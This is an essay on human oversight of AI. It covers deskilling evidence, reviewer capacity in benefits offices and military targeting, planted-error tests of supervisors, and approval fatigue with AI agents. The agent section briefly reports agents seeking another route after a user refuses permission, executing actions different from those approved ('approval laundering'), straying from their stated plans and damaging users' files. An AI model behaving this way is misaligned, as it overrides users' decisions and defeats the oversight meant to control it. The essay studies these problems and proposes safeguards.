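*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the screen, and the centres used it on some days but not on others. The study compared examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with examinations done without it in the three months after.

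The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

But anything else that changed that winter could also have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the two groups of patients probably remained after the adjustment. Zhou also notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can greatly affect what they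 find.

A further reason for doubt is that the detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the same doctors had reached before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilling may have made AI look better in earlier trials than it is, because the doctors in the comparison groups had got worse. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

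The drop was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Some doctors' starting rates may have been unusually high that autumn by chance. The researchers acknowledge this possibility for the centres that started with high rates.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. To rule out other changes over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months. That is plausible, but then AI is also unlikely to have made them forget what an adenoma looks like. A lapse in attention would explain the fall better, and the researchers suggest that doctors used to prompts may be less motivated and focused without them.

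### Two studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

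| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the removal differed significantly from its rate at the start. The margin of error allows for a small decline among the experienced doctors, but probably not one as large as in Poland. However, the Norwegian measure excludes small growths, so it could have missed a decline limited to those.

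The timing also differed, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would not help much in an emergency, when a supervisor has to take over from a system they were using until a moment ago. The Polish doctors are therefore the better comparison for such a supervisor.

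*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on a single centre that installed AI in half its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients seen between 2021 and 2023, adenoma detection without AI did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve naturally over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which is fair. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating". Their study is a good reason for hospitals to measure what doctors can do without AI, but it does not establish that experienced professionals lose their skill.

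### Less effort after a few minutes

People may put in less effort after using AI for only a short time. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave 354 people 15 fraction problems online. Some had an AI assistant that would supply the answer on request, but the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems.

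Participants who had used the assistant solved 57% of those three problems, against 74% for people who had never had it. They also skipped 20% of the problems, against 11%. A quarter of an hour is too short for adults to forget how to subtract fractions, so they had probably stopped trying as hard, or had missed the practice that the others got from the earlier problems.

The comparison was flawed, though, because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and a weak participant with the assistant could pass that test by copying. In a second experiment they screened people with a test taken without AI, which left 585 participants. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

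People who said they had mostly asked the assistant for answers did worst, solving 65%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start. Their pay also didn't depend on their results, and a benefits officer whose mistake could leave a family without money has more reason to keep trying.

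For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks they used it for. People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who had more confidence in their own ability reported more. Many also described shifting from producing work to checking it.

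This survey recorded what people said about their effort at one moment. It did not test whether their skills had declined, so it does not prove deskilling. Making less effort may even be sensible, for example when someone uses AI to format a table and saves their attention for the figures in it.

### Skills that people never acquire

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers have randomly assigned them to learn with or without AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost, the trial covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023.

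In a school trial, students who practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT got 48% better grades on the practice problems than students who had only their books and notes, but did 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Another group used a version that had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. Its practice grades were 127% better than those of the students with books, and most of the harm on the exam disappeared. The trial covered only a few weeks of one subject at one school, but it shows how badly practice results can mislead. A manager who saw only the assisted work would have thought the chatbot group was learning more than the students with books.

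In a trial at the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports that the group with the assistant scored 50% on average and the other group 67%. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

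The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the skill a supervisor of AI-written code needs most. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, and they probably learned more from doing so than from the finished code.

Some people did learn with the assistant. Groups that asked it to explain concepts or the code it had written averaged 65% to 86% on the quiz, while groups that let it write or repair the code averaged 24% to 39%. Each group had two to seven people, who chose their own approach, so the figures are only suggestive. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not predict longer-term skill.

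The students and programmers in the two trials were learning something new, so none of them lost a skill. More than half of the programmers had been coding for at least seven years, and nothing suggests that they became worse at the languages they already knew. The danger is therefore greatest with the next generation of supervisors, as Bainbridge feared for process plants.

That danger is also hard to see in an organisation's ordinary records. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that companies can observe how people use their existing skills much more easily than whether they are forming new ones. According to the paper, current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

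### Which skills a supervisor still needs

Losing a skill does not always matter. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors with reliable AI may practise spotting growths less and focus on other tasks, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They compare this shift to what happened with calculators and autopilot, and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing, impaired or misleading.

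Budzyń and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from aviation, saying that excessive automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. Both views can be right. A pilot may fly worse by hand than pilots did fifty years ago and still be safer on an ordinary day, because the autopilot does most of the flying, but the lost skill matters when the autopilot fails. Flying by hand also depends partly on physical coordination, so pilots' experience is only a rough guide to how a benefits officer's judgment would hold up.

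Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish several ways supervision can reduce harm, two of which require quite different skills. Someone who takes over when the system fails must be able to do the whole job, while someone who looks for the system's errors needs to recognise a wrong answer, which may take less skill. For example, an officer who reviews flagged benefit claims must be able to tell a strange but honest explanation from a false one, but does not need to calculate fraud probabilities by hand.

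The AI Act and California's two laws on automated decisions do not expressly require supervisors to stay able to do the task unaided. Article 26 of the AI Act comes close, because it requires deployers to give oversight to people with the "necessary competence". A court could read this as a continuing duty, which a hospital would breach by relying on a supervisor whose competence had faded. But the article does not mention practising without the system or testing what people can do alone, so a certificate from a course on the software could appear to be enough.

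A drafter could fill this gap with one sentence requiring deployers to ensure, and regularly check, that the people they assign to oversight can do, without the system, the parts of the task needed to recognise its errors or take over from it. Employers could comply in several ways, though the evidence for each is uneven.

### Practice without the machine

Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals schedule periods in which doctors work with the AI switched off. The support for this is mainly common sense and older evidence about automation. The Polish doctors worked without AI on many days, and their detection rate without it still fell. If the cause was inattention, more such days might not help unless the doctors also got feedback on their performance.

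Some patients would be worse off, because doctors find fewer adenomas without AI. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. On those figures, if a hospital switched the AI off for 100 of every 1,000 patients, doctors would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients, and advanced growths, the more dangerous kind, in about one fewer.

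Other hospitals might lose less by having doctors work without AI. Zhou's hospital found no significant benefit from AI and stopped using it. But *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in American veterans' hospitals, in which AI increased detection for doctors of every skill level. A hospital with similar results should prefer practice on simulators or recorded examinations, which van de Sande and colleagues also suggest. This takes staff time but doesn't put patients at risk.

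The choice is easier for a benefits office, because officers can decide old claims with the model's referral removed and no claimant has to wait longer. However, officers may take less care because they know these cases are not live.

### Recording a judgment first

An organisation can also make supervisors record their own answer before they see the machine's. They then practise on real cases every day, and the organisation learns how often they are right without it. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca's team in which measures such as making people wait for the AI's output reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. This is evidence about single decisions, but it is reasonable to guess that such measures also preserve skill over years. The finding that students learned more from hints than from answers supports that guess a little.

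How much time a first judgment adds depends on what the machine is for. A doctor who would read every scan anyway only needs extra time to write down a diagnosis. But the supermarket chain bought its hiring tool so that nobody would have to read all 3,000 applications, which would take 150 hours at three minutes each. The chain could instead require a first judgment on a random tenth, which would take 15 hours and give the recruiter 300 CVs to assess without the tool.

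When people must enter their own answer before seeing the machine's, some will enter anything just to see it. An employer can discourage this by checking these first answers against the correct ones, where those later become known. The method also doesn't suit software that marks a live image, as in colonoscopy, because the doctor sees the scene and the AI's marks at the same time.

### Testing people without AI

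A regular test would show whether a supervisor still has the skill, whatever the employer does to preserve it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) offers some support from competitive programming. It followed 10,419 users of an online practice site that has no enforced limits on AI. A style of practice that the paper associates with AI was correlated with slower growth in skill among users with no link to the major contests, but not among users with such a link. One explanation is that people who learned with AI's help can qualify for contests that ban it, while people who let it do the work cannot.

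If that is right, tests help an employer choose capable supervisors, but they don't make anyone more capable. An employer that finds a weak supervisor still has to provide practice or assign someone else.

Someone also needs to monitor the tests. In their early pilot studies, Shen and Tamkin found that about a third of one group who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. They got reliable results only after switching to another recruitment platform and recording people's screens. An online quiz that supervisors take at their desks would therefore be weak evidence of what they can do without AI.

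Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. This makes sense for a whole department, but one doctor's routine results vary too much by chance to replace a test. To reliably detect a fall from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need roughly 800 unaided examinations by that doctor before the change and another 800 after it. A set of prepared cases with known answers would give a usable result much sooner, because the tester can choose difficult cases and give everyone the same set.

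Preparing the cases costs money, and they go out of date as the work changes. Staff may also fear for their jobs. A law could reduce that fear by requiring employers to offer practice and a second attempt before removing anyone from supervision.

### Protecting training posts

None of these measures helps if nobody learns the job. When AI takes over the simple cases, an employer has little reason to hire beginners, and in fifteen years it may have no experienced people left to supervise the difficult cases. A legislature could require large deployers to keep a minimum number of posts in which trainees, under a senior colleague, decide cases themselves before starting to use the system.

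The trials with students and programmers support giving beginners some unaided work, but they do not show how much. The seven inexperienced Norwegian doctors are a counterexample, because they found more growths with AI and their detection without it was no worse afterwards. After adjustment, their unaided detection was also no better, although an average of about 17 months had passed since the first phase. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether they would have improved more by training without AI.

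In a letter printed beside that of van de Sande and colleagues, the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend periodic sessions without AI for trainees and structured tests of competence. This is less drastic than keeping AI from beginners altogether. Another option, suggested by the hint-giving chatbot in the Turkish trial, is to let trainees use AI that withholds the answer until they have tried.

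Training posts are probably the most expensive of these measures, because the employer pays people to do work that software could do faster. The assistant saved Shen and Tamkin's programmers two minutes, but it was a chatbot. An agent that completes a whole task by itself can save hours, so forgoing one costs the employer more. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with such agents, which would also make training posts more necessary.

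An employer that pays for training may also lose the trainee to a competitor that doesn't. If every employer waits for the others to train people, all of them will eventually run short of people who can tell when the machine is wrong. This is a good argument for requiring every deployer of a high-risk system in a profession to pay into a shared training fund, instead of placing the duty on each employer alone.

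## Setting the time, staffing and tests that supervision needs

A supervisor who can still judge a case without the machine also needs time to do it. A drafter can check in advance whether a mandate leaves enough, using three numbers:

*reviewers on duty = cases × hours per case ÷ hours available*

The supermarket chain's 3,000 applications take 150 hours to review at three minutes each. To finish in one 40-hour week, the chain needs four recruiters who do nothing else. If it has only one, it can wait almost a month, read fewer applications or accept a review in name only.

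### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The first day's rate was an average of about one target every 86 seconds. The forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps planners identify and rank targets.

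If a team needs 30 minutes to review a target, reviewing 1,000 targets in a day takes 500 hours of work. The 30 minutes is an assumption, not a reported figure, and a building in a town might take much longer than a radar station in the desert. At that rate, the army would need 21 teams on duty at all times, which means 63 teams working eight-hour shifts. Over the 38 days the average was about 340 targets a day, which eight teams on duty could handle. An army that staffed for the average would have had well under half the teams it needed on the first day.

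But the 86 seconds is the pace of the strikes and doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. Officers can review targets before a war starts. Three teams working around the clock could have done the same 500 hours of review in a week, if the list had been ready in time.

Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that the demand for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalise targets. Maven did in minutes much of the work on target lists that had once taken staff hours. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, said in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that operators had very little time to check that they were aiming at legitimate military targets.

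A military order could set a minimum review time per target, starting when the target's file is complete. A commander who wanted 1,000 strikes on the first day would then have to finish the files earlier, assign more reviewers or strike fewer targets.

### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. The school stood on land that once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a military site. Satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

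People disagree about how much the software is to blame. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the newspaper that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that former military officials blamed humans for feeding Maven old data. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Central Command's chief has said humans kept the final authority over what to attack.

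The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public accounts of its investigation rely on unnamed officials. But these explanations are compatible, because people can fail to update a record, rely on software to detect that it is out of date, and have too little time to discover that the software hasn't.

Thirty minutes of review would have helped only if the reviewers had looked beyond the target's file. Comparing Maven's entry with the main database would not have exposed the error, because the error was in the database and the two matched. A recent satellite image or the school's website would have revealed it. Military Times also reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. A military lawyer who starts from a finished justification may be less likely to look for evidence outside the file.

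Some of these checks can run as fast as the machine. Targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public maps and sending any anomalies to a person, according to NDTV. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies.

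The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the school. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the error. If each member could review a target alone in 30 minutes, ten people could cover 240 targets in twelve hours, and one person could cover 24. At that rate, even the full team could not have reviewed the whole list in a day. It would have had to start earlier or focus on targets close to civilians, which would have included a site next to a naval base in a town.

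### The reports on Lavender

The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli intelligence system, is partly about how long people looked at each name. In April 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call reported that the system had marked 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants and was right about 90% of the time (Fortune, 2024). One intelligence source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man (quoted in Longreads, 2024).

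If the 90% figure is right, about 3,700 of those names were mistakes, and checking that a target is male cannot catch a man the system wrongly marked. Checking 37,000 names takes 206 hours at twenty seconds each, or 18,500 hours at thirty minutes each. Fifty analysts working eight hours a day could finish the longer checks in about 46 days, which is slow in a war but feasible for an army.

The Israel Defense Forces call the claims about their systems completely false. Their statement (IDF, 2024, updated October 2026) describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. They say an analyst must assess the evidence independently, an intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike.

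The allegations returned in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary based on 24 anonymous interviews. The army said that nobody could verify the interviewees' identities, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza*. It also said that the interviewees from intelligence usually described only the early stages of targeting, as JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians* reports. The second objection is fair, since a 20-second check could come before a much longer one. But the army's statement describes what its procedures require, and doesn't give figures for how long analysts spent on each name or what share of names they rejected. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) likewise argues that the legal and ethical question is whether enough analysts vetted the names before passing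 them on.

The length of such a list is also a choice. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, who have studied Lavender, say that it gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and that the army sets a threshold above which everyone becomes a target. The army denies that anyone becomes a target this way. But wherever a score decides which cases staff review, as it does in Britain's benefits office, managers can lower the threshold in a moment and lengthen the queue without hiring anyone. A law could prohibit a system from referring more cases than the available staff can review if they spend the minimum time on each.

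### Counting both kinds of mistake

Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too little, but having enough time does not guarantee a useful review. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 20 wrong. Supervisors examine every case and catch half of the errors, leaving ten. They also wrongly reverse 1% of the 980 right decisions, which adds 9.8 errors on average. The total is 19.8, compared with 20 without review. At five minutes a case, the review takes about 83 hours and reduces the total by 0.2 errors.

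A manager would need the catch rate, the false override rate and the system's own error rate to find out that the review achieves almost nothing. On its own, the 50% catch rate might seem fairly satisfactory, and the false override rate would look excellent because supervisors did not override 99% of the right decisions.

The results should also list the two kinds of error separately, because one may do more harm than the other. If the supervisors reversed wrongful refusals for ten families but wrongly approved 9.8 small payments, the 83 hours may have been well spent.

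Override rates alone can't provide any of this. Here are three supervisors who each review the same 1,000 decisions and override 20 of them:

| Supervisor | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions reversed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 2 | 18 | 36 |

All three have an override rate of 2%. An inspector who saw only that figure could not tell a supervisor who removes most of the errors from one who nearly doubles them.

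### Testing with planted errors

To fill in such a table, an inspector has to know the right answers, and one way to ensure this is to plant errors. The tester takes cases with known answers, changes the system's output to a wrong one in some of them, mixes all the cases in with the ordinary work and counts how many of these errors the supervisors correct. The tester also leaves some right outputs unchanged to measure how often supervisors reverse good decisions. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a supervisor who misses them should get a break, a different task or retraining.

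A test with planted errors only estimates the supervisors' true catch rate. If they catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 71% to 87%. If they catch 16 of 20, it runs from about 58% to 92%, and if they catch 320 of 400, it runs from about 76% to 84%. So if a law required a catch rate of 75%, a score of 80 out of 100 would not reliably show that the supervisors met it. The law should specify the number of planted errors and whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval has to meet the required rate.

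Measuring false overrides takes a much larger test because they are rarer. If supervisors reverse 10 of 1,000 right decisions, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. That range includes the rate of about 1.02% above which review starts to do harm in the example with 20 wrong decisions, so even 1,000 test cases would not show whether the review was worth having. An organisation can pool results from many supervisors to get enough cases, but it then learns less about each one.

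*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If each rating were simply right or wrong, and every disagreement had reversed one, the review would have reduced errors only if the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time. But the experts often recognised a problem without changing their own rating. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. A test should therefore measure whether supervisors correct errors as well as whether they notice them.

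The experts also caught larger errors more often. They caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. An employer that wanted a good score could plant only obvious errors, so someone else should choose the errors, preferably from mistakes the system has made.

Errors of omission can be hard to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak tested AI systems, but people also find it hard to notice missing information. In Minab, the main database lacked the crucial fact that the site was now a school.

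Planted errors should also be rare. If a tenth of the cases are obviously wrong, supervisors will pay more attention than they normally do, and the test will overstate their usual catch rate. Spreading 100 planted errors over 10,000 cases avoids most of this problem but takes longer. Somebody must also keep track of the planted errors, because otherwise a planted refusal that a supervisor misses would go out to a real claimant. For weapons, errors should be planted only in exercises, never in a live target list.

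Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Staff who fear this may start to look for canaries and neglect everything else. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. This warning sign is easy to track, but a supervisor may have become faster with practice, so the supervisor should be tested before anyone concludes that the reviews have become less careful.

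Testers should also check real decisions afterwards. Larry Lewis, a former adviser on civilian harm to the State and Defense departments, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies less in whether a human or a machine decides than in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. The sample of decisions checked has to include cases that the system did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of American food benefits in which staff corrected 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged. Reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target for payment errors, and adding ordinary reviews raised the number to 24. Even when staff corrected every flagged error, the numbers were 21 and 27, because some kinds of error were never flagged.

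### Fewer cases, delayed advice and second reviewers

Giving each supervisor fewer cases is the most obvious remedy, but it is expensive, so an employer will want to know how many more errors supervisors catch with the extra time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured the effect of extra lookups on an AI reviewer that checked figures from company accounts. The reviewer caught none of the faulty drafts without looking anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may improve faster or slower with extra time, and an employer can measure this by repeating a planted-error test with two, five and ten minutes per case.

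The same paper gives a rule for when a full check is worth the time. It puts a full check at 27 minutes and the harm from a missed error at ten hours, or 600 minutes. Checking every draft is then worthwhile if more than 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%, of drafts are wrong. When a missed error kills people, the harm is so large that a long review is justified even if errors are very rare. The rule assumes that a full check finds every error and creates none, so the threshold for human supervisors will be higher.

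Requiring supervisors to record a view before they see the machine's advice has better evidence behind it than most remedies, and may also preserve their skills. Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, so few people may use this procedure if an employer makes it optional. It saves supervisors little or no time, so it suits serious decisions that are not too numerous, such as diagnoses or refusals of asylum.

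A second supervisor can help or do harm, depending on the rule for settling disagreements. Suppose two supervisors independently judge the same 1,000 decisions, 20 of which are wrong. Each catches half of the errors and wrongly reverses 1% of the correct decisions.

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions left | Right decisions reversed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| One supervisor | 10 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
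| Two supervisors, either can reverse | 5 | 19.5 | 24.5 |
| Two supervisors, both must agree to reverse | 15 | 0.1 | 15.1 |

If either supervisor can reverse a decision, they catch three-quarters of the errors but introduce enough new ones that the total rises. If both must agree to a reversal, the total falls by a quarter, though most of the original errors remain. Requiring agreement also adds little work, because the second supervisor reviews only the 20 or so cases that the first wants to change.

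The option with the lower total can be the worse choice if its errors do more harm. When an AI system proposes air strikes, a reversal usually means waiting or choosing another target, while a missed error can mean bombing a school, so either reviewer should be able to stop a strike. For benefit payments, it makes more sense to require both reviewers to agree before a refusal, because a wrongful reversal could itself leave someone without money.

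A second supervisor adds little unless the two judge independently, as is also true of the two people who must confirm a biometric match. Litvak found that the problems different AI reviewers caught overlapped only partly, but didn't measure false alarms, which also add up when reviewers' findings are pooled.

### Interfaces and the work itself

Software companies often propose better interfaces, which cost less than extra staff, but the results so far are modest. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people who checked the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. With the usual long display of steps and summaries, participants missed small but important errors. The researchers then designed an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not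 make them meaningfully more accurate.

Finding errors faster is useful because the same staff can cover more cases. The added confidence is a worry because a supervisor who feels sure has less reason to check again. An employer that judged the new interface by asking its users would probably have overestimated how well it worked.

Supervisors also have to want to do the job well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for errors where they knew the AI was weak, or to make sure that borderline cases got a fair mark. That seems a better use of the time, provided that somebody also samples the rest to find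 weaknesses the supervisors didn't already know about.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month field study of eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't see whether their corrections had any effect. The researchers made six changes to the interface. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more stimulating, and a way to share cases with colleagues gave the tutors a sense of community, but they still doubted that their corrections mattered.

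They had some reason to, since the university used their feedback to update the assistant only once, a problem that no screen design can fix. The study was small and examined the tutors' experience, not the share of errors they caught. Still, an employer can easily tell supervisors what happened after each correction and whether anyone repaired the fault behind it. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend shifts, breaks and rotation between tasks, and argue that nobody should supervise a system if they benefit from having its output approved. Their position paper did not test these measures, though most are ordinary practice in other tiring jobs.

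### Agents that act too fast for approval

Many products ask the user to approve an AI agent's actions one by one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let actions through without a prompt, for instance by turning on a mode that allows everything, because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

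Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described much the same habit. They clicked through familiar prompts, became less careful over time and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that a user trusts the agent, and a developer should not treat it as permission to stop asking for approval.

More prompts can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who is sent five actions a day with one who is sent five hundred. Over an eight-hour day, the first has 96 minutes for each action and the second has 58 seconds. In the paper's model, each request uses up the reviewer's attention and makes rubber-stamping more likely, so the agent is safest when it sends far fewer than all of its actions for review. This result comes from a model, not an experiment on people, but the complaints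 about prompts are consistent with it.

Slower agents would not solve the whole problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a single action may not contain what the reviewer needs to know. Suppose an agent opens a list of patients, copies it into a spreadsheet, and an hour later attaches the spreadsheet to an email. Each step looks routine, and only someone who remembers the first step will see that the last one sends medical records to a stranger. The paper also cites work on "approval laundering", in which the agent executes a different action from the one the user approved.

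*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness, and that Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause it deliberately. The paper lists alternatives such as reviewing a plan before the agent starts, flagging irreversible actions and redirecting the agent during a task.

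Reviewing one plan takes far less time than reviewing 300 actions, and the plan shows how the steps fit together. But Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers rely on an agent's plan to tell them what it will do, though the agent may not follow it. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents also look for another route after a user refuses permission. So separate software should block actions outside the approved plan, and a refusal should apply to any action that would produce the unwanted result, not only to the refused command.

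If an agent acts once a second and a person needs 30 seconds to judge an action, one agent would need 30 reviewers. No employer will pay for that, and a law that required it would either in effect ban the agent or lead reviewers to sign off on actions without judging them. For most actions, people can only be on or over the loop, with software-enforced limits, a log of the agent's actions, a way to undo them, and regular tests on samples. For instance, automatically backing up a user's files would do more good than asking for approval of every change.

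A drafter can still require human approval for the few actions that nobody can undo, such as large payments, permanent deletions and messages to outsiders. Each approval request should state the action's effect in plain words, and the law should cap the number of requests per reviewer, using the same arithmetic as for target lists. If the agent proposes irreversible actions faster than reviewers can handle under that cap, it has to wait in a queue, or the law has to forbid it from taking those actions.

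## Supervising AI through public institutions and elected bodies

Under *institutional oversight*, public bodies decide whether an AI system may be used and when it must be withdrawn. They also audit systems in use. This oversight can replace the review of individual decisions or operate alongside it. Staffing rules, planted errors and caps on approval requests apply only once someone has decided that a system should run.

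One advantage of institutional oversight is that it takes less staff time than reviewing every case. If British officers spent five minutes on each of the 1.4 million benefit advances that DWP paid in 2024/25, they would need about 117,000 hours. Twenty experts studying the fraud model full-time for a year would work about 36,000 hours. The experts could also find patterns that no single file reveals, such as the model flagging one nationality too often. But they would never learn that a particular claimant had a good explanation, so institutional oversight can't fully replace someone who reviews individual cases.

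### Green's two stages

Green, whose survey found that officials supervise algorithms poorly, proposes that a government agency get permission before it uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. In the first stage, the agency answers two questions in a written report.

The first question is whether the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Some uses are forbidden outright, and Green includes police facial recognition and predictive policing among them because better accuracy would not make them just. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm must have passed tests of accuracy and fairness on the task in question, with stricter tests when the stakes are higher, and outsiders must be able to see its code, its training data and how its developers built it.

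| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm deserves little trust** | People decide; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Algorithm deserves trust** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

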